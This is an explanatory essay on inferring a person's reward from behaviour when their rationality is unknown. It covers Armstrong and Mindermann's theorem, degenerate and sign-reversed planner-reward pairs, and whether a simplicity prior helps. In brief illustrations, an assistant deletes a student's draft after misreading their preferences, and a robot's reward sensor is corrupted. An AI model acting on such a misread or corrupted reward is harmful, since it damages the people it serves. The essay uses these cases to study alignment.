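# Inferring a person's reward from behaviour when their rationality is unknown

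## Rewards, planners and what it means to identify them

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods that infer what a person wants from what they do. But behaviour also depends on how well the person plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it. The student may have wanted to finish on time but underestimated the work, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy, or may not have minded being late.

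Different combinations of goals and beliefs can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the paper takes five weeks, and the student starts four weeks before the deadline and finishes a week late. The student might have expected the work to take two weeks and wanted to finish two weeks early. They might also have correctly expected five weeks and been content to hand it in a week late. Shah and colleagues raise a third reading, odd but possible, in which the student expected six weeks and aimed to finish two weeks late. The start date is the intended finish date minus the expected duration, so an observer who sees only the start date can't work out the other two.

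Anyone who wants to help the student has to choose an interpretation of the behaviour, and a bad choice can do harm. Suppose the observer attributes the late nights to hyperbolic discounting, the habit of giving immediate rewards far too much weight relative to later ones. The observer might then conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant program acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

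A machine could copy a person's behaviour without inferring their reward, but if it copied the student, it would miss deadlines too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list the cases where learning what someone wants is better than copying what they do: when the machine has to outperform the person, work in a new environment, or be interpretable. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated four-legged ant that learned to walk by imitation and failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. An ant trained on an inferred reward developed a new crawling gait. Their largest practical example is Google Maps, which inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to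 24 per cent. For a route planner or a robot, the inferred preferences need not be the real ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a false reward function does no harm if the aim is imitation and the imitation is good, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to understand a person's preferences, as it is here.

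### The parts of the problem

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of someone making a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The definitions below follow Armstrong and Mindermann, but the details about the student are invented.

| Term | Meaning | For the student |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation the person is in | Three weeks left, half a draft |
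| Action | Something the person can do there | Write, or take the evening off |
| Environment | The states, the actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another | An evening's writing usually adds a page and sometimes adds nothing |
| Reward function, $R$ | A number for each action in each state, standing for what the person wants | Submitting on time: 1. An evening off: 0.1 |
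| Policy, $\pi$ | The rule saying what the person does in each state, or with what probability | Start when four weeks remain |
| Planner, $p$ | The function that turns a reward function into a policy | Count back from the target date, using an estimate three weeks too short |
| Compatible pair | A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy: $p(R)=\pi$ | That planner, together with a wish to finish two weeks early |
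| Regret | How much less reward a policy earns than the best available policy | If starting seven weeks ahead earns 1 in total and starting four weeks ahead earns 0.3, the regret is 0.7 |

The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. It assigns a policy to *every* reward function, including those the person does not have. A full description of the student's planner would therefore cover what the student would have done if they had wanted to finish late, or had hated writing, which nobody can observe. Shah and colleagues also make the environment an input to the planner, so that one planner can account for a person's behaviour across several tasks.

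Regret has an exact form. Write $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ for the total reward a policy can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, and $V_R^{*}(s)$ for the most that any policy could expect. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)=V_R^{*}(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s).$$

Armstrong and Mindermann keep every reward between −1 and 1, so a change of units cannot inflate the regret. They also assume the observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so that a shortage of data cannot explain anything the observer still fails to work out.

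### The usual assumption about planners

To get from a policy to a reward function, the observer has to assume something about the planner. The commonest assumption is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. "Better" refers to the value of an action, which counts the reward now plus whatever the person can expect to collect afterwards by acting as well as possible:

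$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Here $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. The probability of an action is then proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 50 per cent of the time at $\beta=0$, about 73 per cent at $\beta=1$ and about 95 per cent at $\beta=3$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, this probability approaches 100 per cent.

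Under this formula, people often make mistakes that lose little reward and rarely make ones that lose a lot. That describes many slips fairly well, but it is a poor description of the student, who errs in the same direction every time. Shah and colleagues chose the example because the formula has no term for underestimating how long things take, so an observer who relies on it cannot correct for the error.

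Economists derived the same form of choice rule from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always takes the best action, but the observer cannot see some of the person's reasons, so the choices look random. The spread of those hidden reasons takes the place of $1/\beta$ in the formula. For a one-off choice, these models predict the same frequencies as the account in which the person makes mistakes, so even a perfect fit to the formula does not show how rational the person is.

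### The identified set

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix it. The word has spread in many directions: Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts more than two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone. Two are enough for present purposes, and both rest on the identified set, which contains every reward function that remains possible given the behaviour and the assumptions. If the observer is willing to entertain some collection of planners $\mathcal{P}_0$, the set is

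$$\mathcal{I}(\pi)=\{R : p(R)=\pi \text{ for some } p\in\mathcal{P}_0\}.$$

The reward is point identified if only one reward function fits the person's behaviour, up to harmless changes. It is partially identified if several fit but others are ruled out. If none are ruled out, the observer has learned nothing about what the person wants.

Adding a planner to $\mathcal{P}_0$ either leaves the identified set unchanged or enlarges it, so an observer who allows for more kinds of irrationality may learn less about what the person wants. Ruling out planners can shrink the set, but watching the same behaviour for longer cannot, because the definition already takes the whole policy as known.

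At the strict end, $\mathcal{P}_0$ contains a single planner that always optimises. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) works in this setting, using a result from the first paper on inverse reinforcement learning, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Each action the person takes must be worth at least as much as every alternative, which gives a set of inequalities that are linear in the rewards. The reward functions that satisfy all of them therefore form a flat-sided region, which is usually large.

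An observer can learn more from a noisily rational person, because how often the person chooses each action carries information about how much better one action is than another. This is still not enough to identify the reward. In a problem with ten states and three actions, the policy supplies twenty independent numbers (two per state, since the three probabilities must sum to one), while the reward function has thirty. Rawat and Rust note that economists usually make up the difference by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in each state. The remaining freedom of one number per state is called potential shaping, and much is known about it.

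### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that does not

Some of the room in the identified set is of no interest. Adding the same amount to every reward gives a person something for nothing whatever they do, and multiplying every reward by a positive number changes the units. An agent has no reason to care, as Amin and Singh put it, whether its reward comes in dollars or cents. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states and rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same wants: subtract 1 from each and divide by 3. For a perfect optimiser the two versions produce the same best policies in every possible environment. (A noisily rational person would make more mistakes under the smaller numbers, unless $\beta$ rose to compensate.)

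Other ambiguity is harmless for one purpose and serious for another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test. For every reward function that fits the data, one computes the result one needs, such as a best policy for some environment. If the result is always the same, the ambiguity is harmless for that purpose. They prefer this to the common practice of adding assumptions until one reward function is left. Their approach seems more honest, since the extra assumptions may only hide the other candidates.

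A maze from Amin and Singh shows that whether a reward counts as identified can depend on what the observer needs it for. From every starting square, an agent takes the shortest path to a square marked x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x goes that way. An observer who only needs directions for this maze can ignore the difference. But if someone moves the walls so that x is far away and y is close, the best route can differ between the two reward functions.

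### Three sources of ambiguity

Amin and Singh classify the ambiguity by its cause. Representational ambiguity includes the changes of units and baseline, as well as the constant reward function, under which the agent is indifferent between all options. An indifferent agent might do anything, so a constant reward fits any behaviour and no experiment can rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to find the right answer only when the true reward is not constant. This is surely reasonable, but it is still a small assumption about what the agent wants, and no observation supports it.

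The ambiguity in the maze is experimental, meaning that the observer has not yet watched the agent in a situation where the candidate rewards would lead to different behaviour. The observer can resolve it by creating such a situation. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, which gives the observer a first measure of how the two compare. In simulations on ten-by-ten grids, where the largest reward was 10, the best estimate Amin and Singh could get from any single maze was still off by more than 5 on at least one square.

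An experimenter with complete control over the environment can do far better. Amin and Singh's procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst states. It then offers each remaining state against a gamble between those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent's choice changes. If the choice changes when the gamble gives a 50 per cent chance of the best state, the remaining state's reward is halfway between the best and worst rewards. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required.

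The procedure assumes at every step that the agent chooses correctly. Suppose a person is pessimistic about gambles and treats a 60 per cent chance as though it were 50. For the halfway state, which is worth 0.5 to them, their choice flips at 60 per cent, so the experimenter records 0.6. Repeating the test gives 0.6 again. A person who judges the odds correctly and values the state at 0.6 makes the same choices.

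Armstrong and Mindermann add a third source of ambiguity, which is not knowing how rational the person is. They consider it worse than the other two because watching the person in many tasks may not remove it, and acting on the wrong reward can lead to almost arbitrarily large regret. They prove that in the extreme case, with no restriction on the planner, every reward function fits every policy.

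Nobody is going to supply the missing planner in full. Skalse and Abate observe that a complete account of how human wants turn into actions would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people whose rationality is limited. But an observer can make modest, realistic assumptions about rationality without a complete account. The question is how much of a person's reward function those assumptions allow the observer to recover, and how badly the inference fails when they are wrong. The answers would help establish whether the impossibility is a lasting obstacle or a product of assuming nothing.

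## The theorem that every reward fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows the person's policy and environment perfectly but assumes nothing about the planner. The planner can be any function from reward functions to policies, including one that no human brain could compute. The person takes one definite action in each state, but a state can include their whole history, so the setting also covers people whose habits change over time.

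Their Theorem 1 is short. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that

$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The proof uses a planner $p$ that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The identified set therefore contains every reward function, even when the person's behaviour is known perfectly.

The second half of the theorem concerns planners. A planner is compatible with the behaviour if it produces $\pi$ for at least one reward function, so the observer can rule out only planners that never produce $\pi$.

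### Three degenerate pairs

The student with the late paper gives a small example. Let there be two states, "early" (more than four weeks left) and "late" (four weeks or fewer), and two actions, writing and resting. The student rests early and writes late. Three different pairs reproduce this policy exactly:

| Planner | Write early | Rest early | Write late | Rest late | What the student wants |
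|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Exactly what they did |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | The opposite of what they did |

Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate because they fit the behaviour but give no credible account of what the person wants. The same method works for any policy. For the greedy pair, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. Everyone then counts as perfectly rational. If a man walks into a glass door, for example, the observer concludes that he wanted to.

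The last pair in the table is the sign reversal of the greedy one. A sign reversal explains the same behaviour by the opposite reward and a planner that minimises reward where the original maximised it. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of any planner by $-p(R)=p(-R)$, and the two minus signs then cancel:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

Sensible pairs also have sign reversals. Suppose the student wants to finish two weeks early and underestimates the work. The reversed pair is the opposite wish and a planner that flips the sign of the reward before making the same underestimate.

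What an assistant should do depends heavily on which of these pairs it accepts. Under the first, it has no reason to do anything in particular. Under the greedy pair, it should copy the student. Under the sign reversal, it should write while there is plenty of time and stop as soon as the deadline gets close.

If each reward must be −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 reward functions. There are four possible policies, so there are $4^{81}$ planners, or about $6\times10^{48}$. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce the observed policy. An observer who gave every planner equal weight, whatever the student wanted, would therefore learn nothing about what the student wants from seeing the policy.

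### Relabelling the rewards

Banning the planner that ignores its input doesn't help, because the sign reversal is one case of a much more general construction that never uses that planner.

Let $g$ be any one-to-one relabelling of the reward functions, so that each reward function gets exactly one new label and no two share a label. Suppose the person really has planner $p$ and reward $R$. Now define a second planner that undoes the relabelling and then plans as $p$ would:

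$$p'(R')=p\big(g^{-1}(R')\big).$$

Pair this planner with the relabelled reward $g(R)$, and the result is the same policy:

$$p'\big(g(R)\big)=p\big(g^{-1}(g(R))\big)=p(R)=\pi.$$

The sign reversal is the relabelling $g(R)=-R$. For any other reward function $R'$, the relabelling that swaps $R$ with $R'$ and leaves the rest unchanged makes $R'$ fit the behaviour. Every reward function is therefore back in the identified set.

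The relabelled planner is as responsive to reward as $p$, since it produces the same policies in response to different rewards. Requiring that a planner react to its reward, or that it be able to produce all four of the student's possible policies, therefore can't exclude the relabelled versions of $p$ without excluding $p$ too. More generally, if the observer's collection of possible planners contains the relabelled version of every planner in it, then whenever $R$ is in the identified set, $g(R)$ is too.

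To rule out $g(R)$, an assumption about planners must therefore exclude every planner that turns $g(R)$ into the observed policy, including "undo $g$, then plan". To do that, it has to tie particular rewards to particular behaviour. For example, the assumption that the student is more likely to write when writing is worth more than resting excludes the sign reversal of any planner that satisfies it.

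Some relabelled planners are ordinary. Suppose the student estimates the five-week paper at two weeks, so their planner counts back two weeks from the target date. Let $g$ move every target date three weeks later. The relabelled planner undoes $g$ by moving the target three weeks earlier, then counts back two more weeks. It therefore counts back five weeks in total, which is the correct estimate. The relabelling has turned a student with the planning fallacy who wanted to finish two weeks early into a realistic student who was content to be a week late. An observer can dismiss the sign reversal because nobody believes it, but both of these students are of a common kind, so choosing between them takes a much more specific assumption.

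### Watching the person in more environments

New environments resolved the ambiguity in Amin and Singh's mazes, where the agent always optimised. The relabelling argument shows why they need not do so when the person's rationality is in doubt. Let the planner take the environment $M$ as a second input, so that the observer sees a policy $\pi_M=p(R,M)$ for each environment. The planner

$$p'(R',M)=p\big(g^{-1}(R'),M\big)$$

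together with $g(R)$ fits all of these policies at once. The relabelling is the same in every environment, so the observer won't catch the false pair in an inconsistency.

Suppose the student takes on a second project, which needs ten weeks. If they always estimate three weeks too few and aim to finish two weeks early, they expect seven weeks of work and start nine weeks before the deadline. If they estimate correctly and are content to be a week late, they also start nine weeks before. The two explanations would predict the same start date for every further project.

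The second project would be informative if the observer had reason to think that any underestimate is proportional to the length of the job. A student who expects a five-week job to take two weeks would then expect a ten-week job to take four, and would start six weeks before the deadline if they still aimed to finish two weeks early. The observer could then use the start date to distinguish this student from the realistic one. But the extra project helps only because the observer has assumed a form for the bias and that the target stayed the same.

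When the planner is fixed in advance, an inferred reward can carry over to new environments even if it isn't fully identified. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that this holds if the transition probabilities of the environments already observed are linearly independent (roughly, if none is a mixture of the others).

Knowing how a person works inside isn't enough to identify their reward either. Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose whole program is known. It presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. This program fits at least three interpretations. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from tiresome social obligations.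 Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. Armstrong allows that the wiring of a human brain might reveal more, but only if the observer makes further assumptions about how wiring relates to wants.

### How much an assistant can lose

An assistant that doesn't know the reward might still hope for a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. A result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, limits how well caution can do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, for any policy $\pi$ that the assistant follows,

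$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s).$$

The right-hand side is half the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward function. So whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half that maximum under some reward function, and by Theorem 1 that reward function fits the person's behaviour.

The proof needs only one reward function and its opposite. Let $R^*$ be the reward function with the widest gap, $D$, between the best policy and the worst. Reversing the sign of the reward reverses the sign of everything a policy earns, so the best policy for $-R^*$ is the worst for $R^*$. Add up the assistant's regret under the two:

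$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R^*)+\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,-R^*)=\big(\max_{\pi'}V_{R^*}^{\pi'}-V_{R^*}^{\pi}\big)+\big(V_{R^*}^{\pi}-\min_{\pi'}V_{R^*}^{\pi'}\big)=D.$$

The assistant's own earnings cancel. Two numbers that add up to $D$ cannot both be below $D/2$.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, only one of which carries any reward. An agent that doesn't know which one can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses exactly half of the attainable value in either case. Staying put doesn't avoid the problem, because it is also a policy, and under one of the two rewards it is the worst one available.

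The bound concerns the worst case and does not indicate how likely that case is. An observer could rule out nearly every reward function and still face the full bound if $R^*$ and $-R^*$ were among those left. But an assumption that rules out sign reversals removes the pair on which the proof depends, and the guaranteed loss may then be much smaller.

### Where the theorem came from

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had posed the underlying problem in a 2015 blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. Armstrong and Mindermann later called this table the policy. Christiano called this task a vast simplification of the real problem and thought that hardly anyone had made headway on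 it.

Christiano argued that a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes, so a machine has to distinguish those mistakes from the rest of the behaviour to do better than the person. As he put it, "The error model isn't an afterthought". Models are usually trained to predict accurately, and he pointed out that this gives no guidance on how to separate the good part of human decisions from the bad. Theorem 1 makes this point exact, since all compatible pairs predict equally well.

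He thought simple error models were good enough for driving from one place to another, though probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also suspected that progress in cognitive science might show that the question is badly defined rather than answer it.

The mathematics came from Everitt and colleagues' study of a different problem, where a machine observes its reward through a faulty channel. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a robot's reward sensor and produce the maximum reading. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the sensor reads 0.2. The true reward may be 0.2, or it may be 0.8 and the sensor may invert every value. Their Theorem 11 pairs each true reward function $R$ and corruption function $C(x)$ with the alternatives $1-R$ and $C(1-x)$. Both pairs produce the same readings, which is the relabelling argument with $g(R)=1-R$, and the half-regret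 bound follows as before. Whether the robot stays in the shower or leaves to bake cakes, it may be relying on a false reading.

This ancestry caused a dispute when Armstrong and Mindermann submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2018. In the published reviews, the third reviewer objected that Theorem 11 already contained the no-free-lunch part. (No-free-lunch theorems show that no method can succeed on every problem without assumptions about the problems.) According to the reviewer, Armstrong and Mindermann answered that the setting of Everitt and colleagues' paper was "unrelated to reward inference". The reviewer disagreed, since that paper is about whether an agent can infer its true reward, and advised them to emphasise the theorem less and their argument about simplicity more.

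The reviewer seems to have been right about the substance. The planner takes the place of the corruption function, and the policy takes the place of the sensor readings. An observer of people sees actions while the robot sees numbers, which matters in practice, but the proof doesn't depend on this difference. The final paper credits Everitt and colleagues with the bound and calls its own result analogous to theirs.

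Economists had described a related limit that applies even to people who choose perfectly. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argued in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data. Someone who turns down a cigarette may be better or worse off for having been offered it, and the refusal looks the same either way.

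### What a trivial proof can show

Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial and the result unsurprising, since it assumes nothing about the planner. Everitt and colleagues were equally frank about their own result, noting that if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. It is fair to ask whether Theorem 1 matters, because its proof uses nothing specific to people and would work just as well for a ballpoint pen, as one reader of Armstrong's post more or less pointed out.

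Another reader made the objection in more detail, in the comments on a later copy of Armstrong's post. He had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. The sign-reversed readings implied that he had wanted to stab himself, and he thought this was reason enough to discard them. He argued that plenty of natural assumptions are available, and that the failure of one attempt to do without them doesn't show that the problem is hard. Armstrong replied that it is easy to reject any particular reward function, but that nobody had spelled out the natural assumptions in enough detail to arrive at the right one. He added that he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, not to throw it out.

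Both have a point. The knife example rules out the sign reversal, but only because everyone already believes that people rarely want to stab themselves, which the sandwich alone would not have established. The commenter's own proposal also shows how easily a natural assumption can fail. He suggested scoring each pair on how well it predicts the person's actions and on whether its reward is high for what the person did and low for what they did not do, with penalties for complexity. A greedy planner with a reward of 1 for everything the person did and −1 for everything else gets the highest possible score on the first two criteria. The penalties alone would have to separate it from the correct pair, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity cannot do that.

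The theorem does not imply that all reward functions are equally likely. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) separates two claims that people often confuse: that every learning method fails in some situation, and that all methods perform equally well on average. The second claim depends on giving every situation equal weight, an assumption the paper calls unmotivated. Theorem 1 and the half-regret bound are of the first kind. The count of $4^{81}$ planners is of the second, and nobody has a good reason to weight all those planners equally. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes a similar point about the original theorems, in which equal weighting is a tool for proving things and not a recommended belief.

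In Bayesian terms, the observer needs the probability of the behaviour given the reward,

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and this has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Two compatible pairs both predict the behaviour with certainty, so observing it leaves the odds between them exactly where they were. This is more useful than it may look, because it rules out a tempting research plan. An engineer might give a machine a very flexible model of both planner and reward, train it on an enormous record of human behaviour, and expect the right division between the two to emerge. The model could predict every action and still have the reward backwards, and no test of its predictions would reveal the error. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the gap to Hume's, between what is and what ought to be.

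Later researchers have mostly used the theorem to decide where the missing information should come from. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) conclude from it that a method must either assume how rewards turn into behaviour or learn this from tasks where the reward is known, and they choose the second option. Each task with a known reward excludes every planner that would have produced different behaviour for that reward, but does not constrain what the planner does with other rewards. They therefore have to assume that people behave in the same way when the machine is in use as they did in the training data.

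Some sensible-looking assumptions are not enough. After proving Theorem 11, Everitt and colleagues assumed that only a limited number of states have faulty readings. They also assumed an easy environment, in which the agent can never get trapped and high rewards are common. They showed that an agent that uses Bayesian reasoning to correct for the faults can still suffer close to the maximum regret.

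## Whether a preference for simple explanations solves the problem

Theorem 1 allows an observer to prefer some planners to others. The most general such preference is for simple explanations, and researchers usually get around no-free-lunch results this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this approach fails here. They prove part of their case and conjecture the rest, and most of the disagreement since has been about the conjecture.

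### How simplicity usually helps

The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of $x$. A line or two of code can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, so that string has low complexity. For a record of a million coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$. Each extra bit halves the probability, so an explanation ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely.

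Suppose an observer has seen the first half of the alternating string. If every continuation is equally likely, the digits seen so far do not help predict the next one, which is the usual no-free-lunch result. Under a simplicity prior, the string will probably keep alternating, because a program that switches to something else halfway through needs extra code to specify when to switch and what to do next.

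The observer in Theorem 1 already knows the whole policy and has nothing left to predict, so they have to choose between the compatible pairs by simplicity alone.

This makes the choice of programming language more important than usual. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could rig a language so that the correct planner and reward have the code "0" and every other pair has an enormously long code. In ordinary prediction, enough data eventually makes up for a badly chosen language, but here no amount of data can.

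### Two results with proofs

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. These include running a planner on a reward to get a policy, turning a policy into a planner that ignores its input, turning a policy into a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, and flipping the signs of a planner-reward pair. None of these looks hard to program. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop over the actions that stores the best one so far. A language is "$c$-reasonable" if converting any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its sign reversal, adds at most $c$ bits.

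Proposition 7 places the three degenerate pairs within $c$ bits of the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. To prove it, take that simplest pair, run its planner on its reward to get $\pi$, and build the degenerate pair from $\pi$. This recipe is itself a program for the degenerate pair, so

$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\;\le\;K(\text{simplest compatible pair})+c.$$

Proposition 8 concerns sign reversals:

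$$\big|K(-p,-R)-K(p,R)\big|\;\le\;c.$$

Flipping the signs adds at most $c$ bits to a pair's description, and flipping them again restores the original pair, so the two descriptions differ in length by at most $c$ bits.

Both proofs are correct, but a gap of $c$ bits can mean a very large difference in probability. If $c$ is 10, the simpler pair could be a thousand times more likely, and if $c$ is 200, about $10^{60}$ times. So if the sensible pair were the simplest, a simplicity prior might overwhelmingly favour it over the degenerate pairs, despite Proposition 7.

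The third NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper similarly complained that the constant in the submitted version had to satisfy several inequalities at once and could therefore be large. The theorem guaranteed only that the degenerate pairs were among the N simplest pairs, where N grew exponentially with the constant. The reviewer asked for an upper limit on the constant, but the published paper doesn't give one.

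Sign reversal is harder to dismiss, because the gap can be close to zero. Suppose one program for the student picks the start date with the highest reward, and gives 1 for finishing on time and −1 for finishing late. To reverse it, replace "highest" with "lowest" and swap the two numbers. The program is no longer than before, so a simplicity prior gives the two versions about the same probability. If they are the only serious candidates, the expected reward of any policy the assistant might follow is

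$$\tfrac12V_R^{\pi}+\tfrac12V_{-R}^{\pi}=0.$$

An assistant that maximises expected reward would then be indifferent between all its options, even though it had narrowed the possibilities to the true reward and its opposite.

An observer can break this tie by adding a short rule that people pursue their goals rather than avoid them. Armstrong has accepted that about two bits of extra information would eliminate all three degenerate pairs, but he worries that slightly less degenerate pairs would take their place. To exclude those as well, the observer would more or less have to specify the right pair by hand.

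### A conjecture about the sensible pair

A preference for simple explanations misleads the observer badly only if reasonable pairs are much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they conjecture that any such pair is well above the minimum complexity (Conjecture 9). They don't try to define "reasonable" formally, since a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

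One of their three arguments is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about bias. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods. The planner has to specify the size of this effect for each person and each product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair therefore determines how much reward the person loses through bias in every state. This loss is trivial to specify for the degenerate pairs, since it is zero everywhere under two of them and 1 at every step under the anti-greedy one.

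They also argue that behaviour doesn't determine which judgements about rationality to use. People disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change their mind, so a particular way of dividing a policy into planner and reward contains information about whoever chose it. That information has to come from outside the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a rule for inferring what people want from what they do, and nobody has found a simple one that works. The most explicit attempt, economists' method of revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally, so taken literally it implies that anyone who fails at something achievable wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann present this history as evidence but say it is not a proof.

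In Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted paper, the gap in complexity was a premise of a theorem. The theorem required that describing the policy together with the person's biases take more than $5C$ bits beyond the policy alone, where $C$ was the constant. The third reviewer called this a strong, unjustified assumption and suspected that Armstrong and Mindermann had picked the 5 to make the proof work. After reading their reply, the reviewer was convinced by their explanation of why the biases are complex and raised the paper's score, but didn't return to the size of the constant in that update. In the published version the gap is a conjecture, which seems right.

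### Could the sensible pair be the simplest?

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that the case for the conjecture was very weak. He proposed the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. Each degenerate pair contains the policy in some form, so if the shortest way to write the policy is to apply the intended planner to the intended reward, each degenerate pair contains the intended pair and is slightly longer. Proposition 7 is compatible with this hypothesis.

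None of the three arguments refutes the hypothesis. A huge amount of detail about bias makes the sensible pair complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and what matters is the difference in complexity between them. Extra information also doesn't always require a longer program. A harbour's tide tables don't list the moon's position, yet the shortest program that prints many years of them might well compute it. The search failed, but physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, and few people conclude from this that a preference for simplicity is useless in physics.

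Armstrong defended the second argument by comparing the pairs to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus an elaborate new one, the file containing both must be larger unless the two pictures are closely related. The sensible pair unpacks into the policy and a complicated account of the person's biases. Kokotajlo replied that this assumed what was in dispute, because the policy and the biases might be closely related.

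A standard identity about complexity shows how close the two positions are. Let $B$ be the function that gives the person's loss from bias in each state, and let $\pi^*$ be the shortest program for the policy. Anyone who has the sensible pair can compute both $\pi$ and $B$ from it, so, up to a small constant,

$$K(p,R)\;\ge\;K(\pi,B)\;=\;K(\pi)+K(B\mid\pi^*).$$

The last term is the length of the shortest program that works out the biases when given $\pi^*$. The conjecture is true if this term is large. If the hypothesis is true, the term is small, because $\pi^*$ already contains the planner and the reward, and a short program can extract them. As evidence that the term is large, Armstrong points out that nobody has found a simple way to derive biases from behaviour. But nobody has the shortest program for a human being, so the failure to derive biases from behaviour is weak evidence about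 what that program would contain.

Kokotajlo was right that the conjecture remains unproven. His hypothesis is demanding, though, because it requires the most compact description of a person to divide into a goal and a method of pursuing it. One commenter said he would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drove their behaviour. Kokotajlo also had doubts, suspecting that the simplest account of the brain would have many components and that people would then have to debate which ones a machine should respect and which it should improve on.

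An example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows that labelling the components can be difficult even in a tiny program. Alice has an excellent poker hand, but Bob is betting as though his is better. She calls, either because she wants his money or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. If she wants money, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. If she wants to flatter him, her program estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. It is easy to see what each Alice wants when the variables are labelled, but nothing in a brain has such labels.

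### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo objected more broadly that the argument proves too much. A physicist explains events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as an observer explains behaviour by combining a planner with a reward. This division also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law that lists everything that will ever happen, or they could be the entire history of the world, with laws that do nothing. Both versions are at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. He argued that if this doesn't discredit simplicity in physics, the same reasoning shouldn't discredit it for preferences.

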